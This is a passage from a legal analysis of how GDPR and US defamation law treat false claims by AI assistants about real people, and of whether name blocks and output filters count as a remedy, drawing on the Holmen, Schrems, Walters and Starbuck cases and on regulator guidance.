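The GDPR also has a separate term, "restriction", for hiding data. Under Article 18, someone who disputes the accuracy of data can have it restricted while the company checks, and the law's preamble mentions making data unavailable to users as one way to do this. A name block fits that description well, but this kind of restriction lasts only until the company finishes checking, and ChatGPT's block on Jonathan Turley was still there after two years. noyb also requested restriction and correction separately. It asked the Norwegian regulator to limit the processing of Holmen's data during the investigation,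 and to order OpenAI to delete the murder story and fine-tune the model (train it further) so that it gives accurate results about him.

### Whether a hidden falsehood is still processed

In a statement published with the complaint, noyb argued that AI companies can't hide false information from users while still processing it internally. "Processing" covers almost anything a company does with personal data, including storing it. If a model's weights hold a garbled account of Brian Hood's role in the bribery scandal, a filter on replies doesn't remove it.

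The argument is harder to apply to Holmen. If ChatGPT made up the murder story word by word, there may be no stored falsehood to remove. But an output filter acts only after the model has written the accusation, so OpenAI's system would still briefly create it. That is probably still processing on noyb's view. A trained refusal would avoid this problem if it stopped the model from writing the accusation.

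The best precedent for accepting suppression comes from search engines. Since a 2014 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice against Google, people have been able to get links removed from the results for their name, but Google can keep the page in its index and show it for other searches. The comparison is imperfect because the page belongs to someone else and its contents are often true, whereas an assistant's false accusation comes from the provider's own system. The Munich court relied on a similar distinction when it held Google responsible for its AI Overviews.

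### Hamburg's view that models hold no personal data

In a July 2024 discussion paper, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that language models store no personal data, so the rights to rectification and erasure don't apply to the model itself. Those rights can still apply to an assistant's answers. On this view, a provider that reliably filters a false claim out of those answers has nothing left to correct.

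Binns and Edwards reject each of the authority's three main arguments:

| Hamburg's argument | Binns and Edwards's reply |
|---|---|
| A model contains only fragments of words, such as "Mü" and "ller" | Many names are whole units in the model's vocabulary, including "Müller" in GPT-4. The model's internal representation of a name also depends on the surrounding text, which often identifies one person |
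| Training turns personal data into abstract numbers that no longer refer to anyone | So do encryption and compression, and encrypted text is still personal data for a company that holds the key |
| The numbers reflect patterns of language, not information about people | A pattern can be information about a person. "2008 US Presidential Election winner" is often followed by "Obama" |

They add that storage is only one form of processing, so Hamburg's conclusion wouldn't follow even if models stored nothing. They also cite Meng and colleagues, who traced particular facts to particular parts of a model.

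The replies are convincing when a model has learned something about the person. Binns and Edwards concede that Hamburg may be right about people with no online presence. They imagine a model that has never encountered a Mia Müller but writes that she lied, because it associates her first name and surname with liars. They might agree that this sentence refers to nobody and is not personal data.

That concession seems too generous if it covers Holmen's case. A user asked about him by his full name, and the answer included his home town and the right number of sons. Any reader in Trondheim would think the answer was about him, whether or not the model had learned anything about him. False information can also be personal data, since otherwise there would be nothing to rectify. Holmen therefore has a strong claim about the answer, even if his claim about the model's weights may be weak.

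In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy authorities, adopted an opinion on AI models that weakened Hamburg's general position. According to CNIL, the French authority, the opinion confirms that the GDPR often applies to models trained on personal data because they can memorise it. A provider may still be able to show that a particular model is anonymous.

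### What regulators accept

According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened investigations into ChatGPT in the spring of 2023. The EDPB set up a taskforce that April to coordinate them. The investigations were still running when the taskforce reported in May 2024, and its report gave only preliminary views, which ThePrint describes as a "common denominator" among the national authorities.

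The taskforce found that OpenAI's measures to inform users were useful but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", according to ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*. A noyb lawyer quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre made the same point about the "tiny disclaimer" under ChatGPT's answers. Binns and Edwards think the taskforce was too timid, because the remedies it suggested were mostly more warnings and explanations. They expect people to believe assistants more as the models improve.

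The taskforce said less about suppression. It noted that OpenAI "suggests users to shift from rectification to erasure" when correction isn't feasible. Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* takes this to mean that people can't have wrong information corrected but can stop ChatGPT from producing it again. That describes OpenAI's offer fairly, but it doesn't establish that the offer was lawful. The law firm William Fry reports that the taskforce expected OpenAI to keep improving how people exercise their rights. "Erasure" may also overstate what OpenAI did, since it may have removed nothing from the model.

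The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) said in its 2024 consultation on generative AI that how accurate a tool must be depends on its purpose. A tool for writing stories needs less factual accuracy than one people use to look things up. That would help a provider whose product writes a crime novel with a character called Holmen, but not one whose assistant answers a question about who the real Holmen is.

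CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (5 January 2026) gives the most detailed guidance on filters. CNIL considers retraining without the data the most effective remedy. A provider can handle many requests in one retraining, and can use a filter in the meantime if retraining takes longer than the one to three months the GDPR allows for a response. If retraining would be disproportionate, the provider can keep the filter.

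Whether it is disproportionate depends on the cost to the provider and the harm to the person. CNIL's two examples of harmful errors are falsely accusing someone of a crime and presenting someone as dead, which closely match the complaints of Holmen and Alexander Hanff. A provider may normally refuse to erase a public figure from a model that properly informs users about that person's role. Binns and Edwards also suggest weighing each request by the seriousness of the harm, because a provider may be unable to satisfy every request without severely damaging the model.

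However, the provider has to show that its filter is effective and robust, which CNIL takes to mean that people "cannot" circumvent it. ChatGPT's name block would fail this test, because adding a middle initial was enough to get Zittrain's name through. Read literally, the condition would rule out nearly every filter, so a regulator would probably have to ask how often a filter fails and in what kind of use.

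CNIL also prefers general rules to a "blacklist" of people who have complained. A provider could, for example, detect names in replies and replace them with pseudonyms wherever the product isn't meant to give out personal data. This could work for a program that summarises contracts, but it would make ChatGPT useless for questions about people, so a general assistant would have to use a blacklist.

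CNIL accepts a list of blocked names if the provider keeps it secure and checks whether its effects on the output reveal who is on it. ChatGPT's list did reveal names, since users identified six people by the error message. The provider must also make sure that the filter is in place wherever the model runs, and give other companies the means to apply it. OpenAI's name block would not have met this requirement, because it did not cover the company's interface for developers.

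CNIL's guidance is a compromise between Hamburg's position and noyb's. It treats most large language models as containing personal data, but accepts that a provider may leave a false claim in a model's weights if removing it would cost too much. CNIL warns that if unlearning techniques improve, providers may have to grant requests they can now refuse. CNIL can't bind the Irish regulator, which now handles Holmen's complaint.

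### Where noyb's complaints stand

Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main European establishment usually leads a cross-border case. OpenAI has an office in Dublin, so noyb tried to persuade the Norwegian authority that this office was not its main establishment. In its complaint, noyb described the office as probably "pro forma" and accused the Irish regulator of protecting companies "by inaction". A LinkedIn search had found only 22 employees there, mostly in sales and customer service. noyb concluded that OpenAI made the decisions about its models in the United States, and that the Norwegian authority could therefore act alone.

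This didn't work. By 30 June 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) was the lead authority, according to noyb's case page. The page still listed the complaint as pending on 24 November 2026, twenty months after Holmen filed it. He had written to OpenAI before complaining and, according to noyb, received only a template answer.

Schrems's complaint about his date of birth has taken a similar path. According to the log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Austrian authority tried to arrange a settlement within a month of receiving the complaint and warned that it would otherwise send the case to Ireland. OpenAI answered Schrems's request for his data in June 2024, though noyb considered the answer incomplete. In September the Austrian authority concluded that it wasn't solely responsible for the case, and in January 2025 the complaint reached a unit of the DPC. In late October 2026,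 noyb's case list, *Artificial Intelligence*, still showed the complaint as pending after two and a half years.

Neither authority has decided whether a block satisfies Article 16. Schrems's case is the better test because OpenAI reportedly refused a correction and offered a block instead. The DPC may first have to decide in Holmen's case whether anything is left to correct, since web search may already have stopped ChatGPT from repeating the murder story.

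### Why notice matters in American defamation law

In the United States, people have mostly challenged false accusations through defamation suits. A public figure has to prove "actual malice" by clear and convincing evidence. *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026) explains that this means the defendant knew the statement was false or showed reckless disregard for whether it was. It doesn't require ill will. A private person like Holmen would generally need to prove only negligence.

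This test is difficult for anyone suing over an assistant's answer. A public figure suing a company has to show that the people responsible for the publication had the necessary state of mind. Nobody at OpenAI reads a reply before the user sees it, so normally no employee knows that it is false. Employees do know that the model sometimes makes things up, but that doesn't show they knew, or seriously suspected, that a particular answer was wrong.

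Once an employee has read a correction request saying that Hood was the whistleblower, the company can hardly claim that nobody there knew. Courts can also treat a refusal to retract as evidence of actual malice. Notice isn't conclusive, though, because the provider may have tried to fix the problem and reasonably believed it had succeeded.

Notice matters less for social networks in the United States because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects them from liability for what their users post, even after a complaint. Binns and Edwards cite American scholars who think Section 230 is unlikely to protect a provider whose own model wrote the text.

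### Walters and Starbuck

Two rulings show how much depends on notice and on the stage of the case. Mark Walters, the radio host whom ChatGPT falsely accused of embezzlement, lost his case against OpenAI in Georgia on 19 May 2025. He had not asked the company for a correction before suing. Robby Starbuck, who had already settled with Meta, is suing Google in Delaware, where Judge Adams refused to dismiss his case on 24 July 2026.

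| | *Walters v. OpenAI* | *Starbuck v. Google* |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of the ruling | Summary judgment, after the parties had gathered evidence | Motion to dismiss, before they had |
| Result | OpenAI won | The case continues |
| Warnings to users | The evidence confirmed that OpenAI displayed them | Google says it displayed them, but they aren't yet in evidence |
| Main argument for actual malice | OpenAI marketed ChatGPT for research although it knew that ChatGPT could make things up | Google ignored his notices and designed its AI to defame him |

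The Georgia court found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the answer about Walters would probably be false. It also considered whether a reasonable reader would have believed the answer, and whether the journalist who received it did. Adams noted that Delaware law doesn't require proof that the recipient believed the statement.

Starbuck's complaint against Google describes a much longer history of warnings. He says he first alerted the company on X in December 2023, when its chatbot Bard falsely linked him to a white supremacist. An employee contacted him that day, but wrote in February 2024 that she had been unable to help and had resigned. By then Google had merged Bard into Gemini. Starbuck sent further notices on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and both reached Google's legal department. He is suing over 22 statements that he says Google's AI made after those notices,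 between 14 August and 17 October.

None of this has been proved. At this stage the court assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether Starbuck could possibly win. Delaware's threshold is lower than the one in federal court, where Keene is suing, so the ruling may not help him much. Google has not argued that the 22 statements are true, and for this motion only, it accepted that an AI's output can be defamatory.

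The court does not yet have even the notices. Adams didn't know which false claims they identified, but thought they might have listed the same 22 and reached the people responsible. That assumption is generous, although Starbuck had plainly warned Google that its AI was defaming him. A letter sent in August could have warned Google about the October story of a shooting only if the AI had already produced something similar.

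Some of Starbuck's other evidence is even weaker. Google's AI allegedly "admitted" that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and that it was engineered to be biased against him. A chatbot doesn't normally have a record of other people's conversations, and it may agree with almost any accusation a user makes. Adams refused to discount these admissions before the parties had gathered evidence. Starbuck also says two people approached him about claims they had read. They are likely to be much more useful witnesses if he can identify them.

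Google also argued that Starbuck's complaint should have explained how Google could have fixed the problem, but Adams knew of no binding authority that required this. Whether Google could have fixed it will probably come up again, because the judge's example of how Starbuck might prove actual malice involves staff who took no action "even while they could do so". Google could then call engineers to explain why no filter or edit is reliable. Starbuck could answer that Meta had found a way to keep his name out of its assistant's written answers.

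In 2009 an English court accepted the kind of argument Google might make. It held that Google was not the publisher of search results that linked a company to the word "scam", even after a complaint, partly because Google had no easy way to keep the words from ever appearing again. Binns and Edwards doubt that the decision is still a reliable precedent, since courts have become less willing to treat automated output as beyond a company's control.

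### Whether notice leads to name blocks

Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, argued in *Large Libel Models?* (2023) for what he calls "notice-and-blocking". Once someone tells an AI company that its program is producing a particular false claim about them, the company should take reasonable steps to block that claim. If it does nothing, a court could treat later repetitions as knowing or reckless falsehoods. He doesn't think warnings to users solve the problem. As Binns and Edwards quote him, providers "tout their general reliability" and merely acknowledge the risk of error.

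The proposal fits Hood's case well, because he could identify one false claim and explain what had happened. Starbuck's case would be much harder. Four of the 22 statements put him at the attack on the Capitol, and nine accused him of sexual misconduct, but the details kept changing. In others, he had an ex-wife who didn't exist, had been convicted of assault or had pleaded guilty after a shooting. A filter for the Capitol claim would have let the other 18 statements through, while a name block would have stopped every one that named him.

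A provider that worries about liability therefore has a reason to choose the cruder fix. In the earlier invented example, a name block withheld 995 harmless replies in a year and caught five of the eight false ones. Adding a second model cut the harmless replies withheld to 50 but caught only four. If *c* is what one needless refusal costs the provider and *L* is what one false reply costs it on average, the name block is cheaper whenever

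$$L > 945\,c$$

If each refusal costs the provider one cent in lost business, the block saves the provider money once a false reply costs more than $9.45. A single lawyer's letter costs far more. The calculation leaves out the harm to namesakes and to users who wanted true information, because the provider doesn't bear that harm.

But *L* depends on the legal standard. Under the actual malice standard, a provider that installs a careful filter and misses one reworded accusation has probably not been reckless, so it might owe little in damages for that reply. A provider under the Munich injunction faces a greater financial risk because it can be fined for each breach. American law therefore gives providers less reason to use name blocks than the calculation suggests, although a provider may still want to avoid the expense of proving in court that it was careful.

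Liability after notice clearly makes a name block attractive, but companies haven't always responded to notice with one. OpenAI seems to have blocked Hood's name after he threatened to sue, and Meta removed Starbuck's name from written answers after he complained but before he sued. But OpenAI apparently never blocked Walters's name, and according to Starbuck, Google received several notices and still let its AI discuss him. OpenAI also blocked Zittrain's name without any complaint.

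Techdirt would remove the incentive by making users liable if they publish an assistant's false claim without checking it, just as people are responsible for misusing other tools. This is reasonable for a journalist or a website owner, who can check a claim before publishing it. It doesn't help a job applicant whose prospective employer reads about a conviction the assistant invented and hires someone else, because the employer has published nothing and the applicant may never find out the reason.
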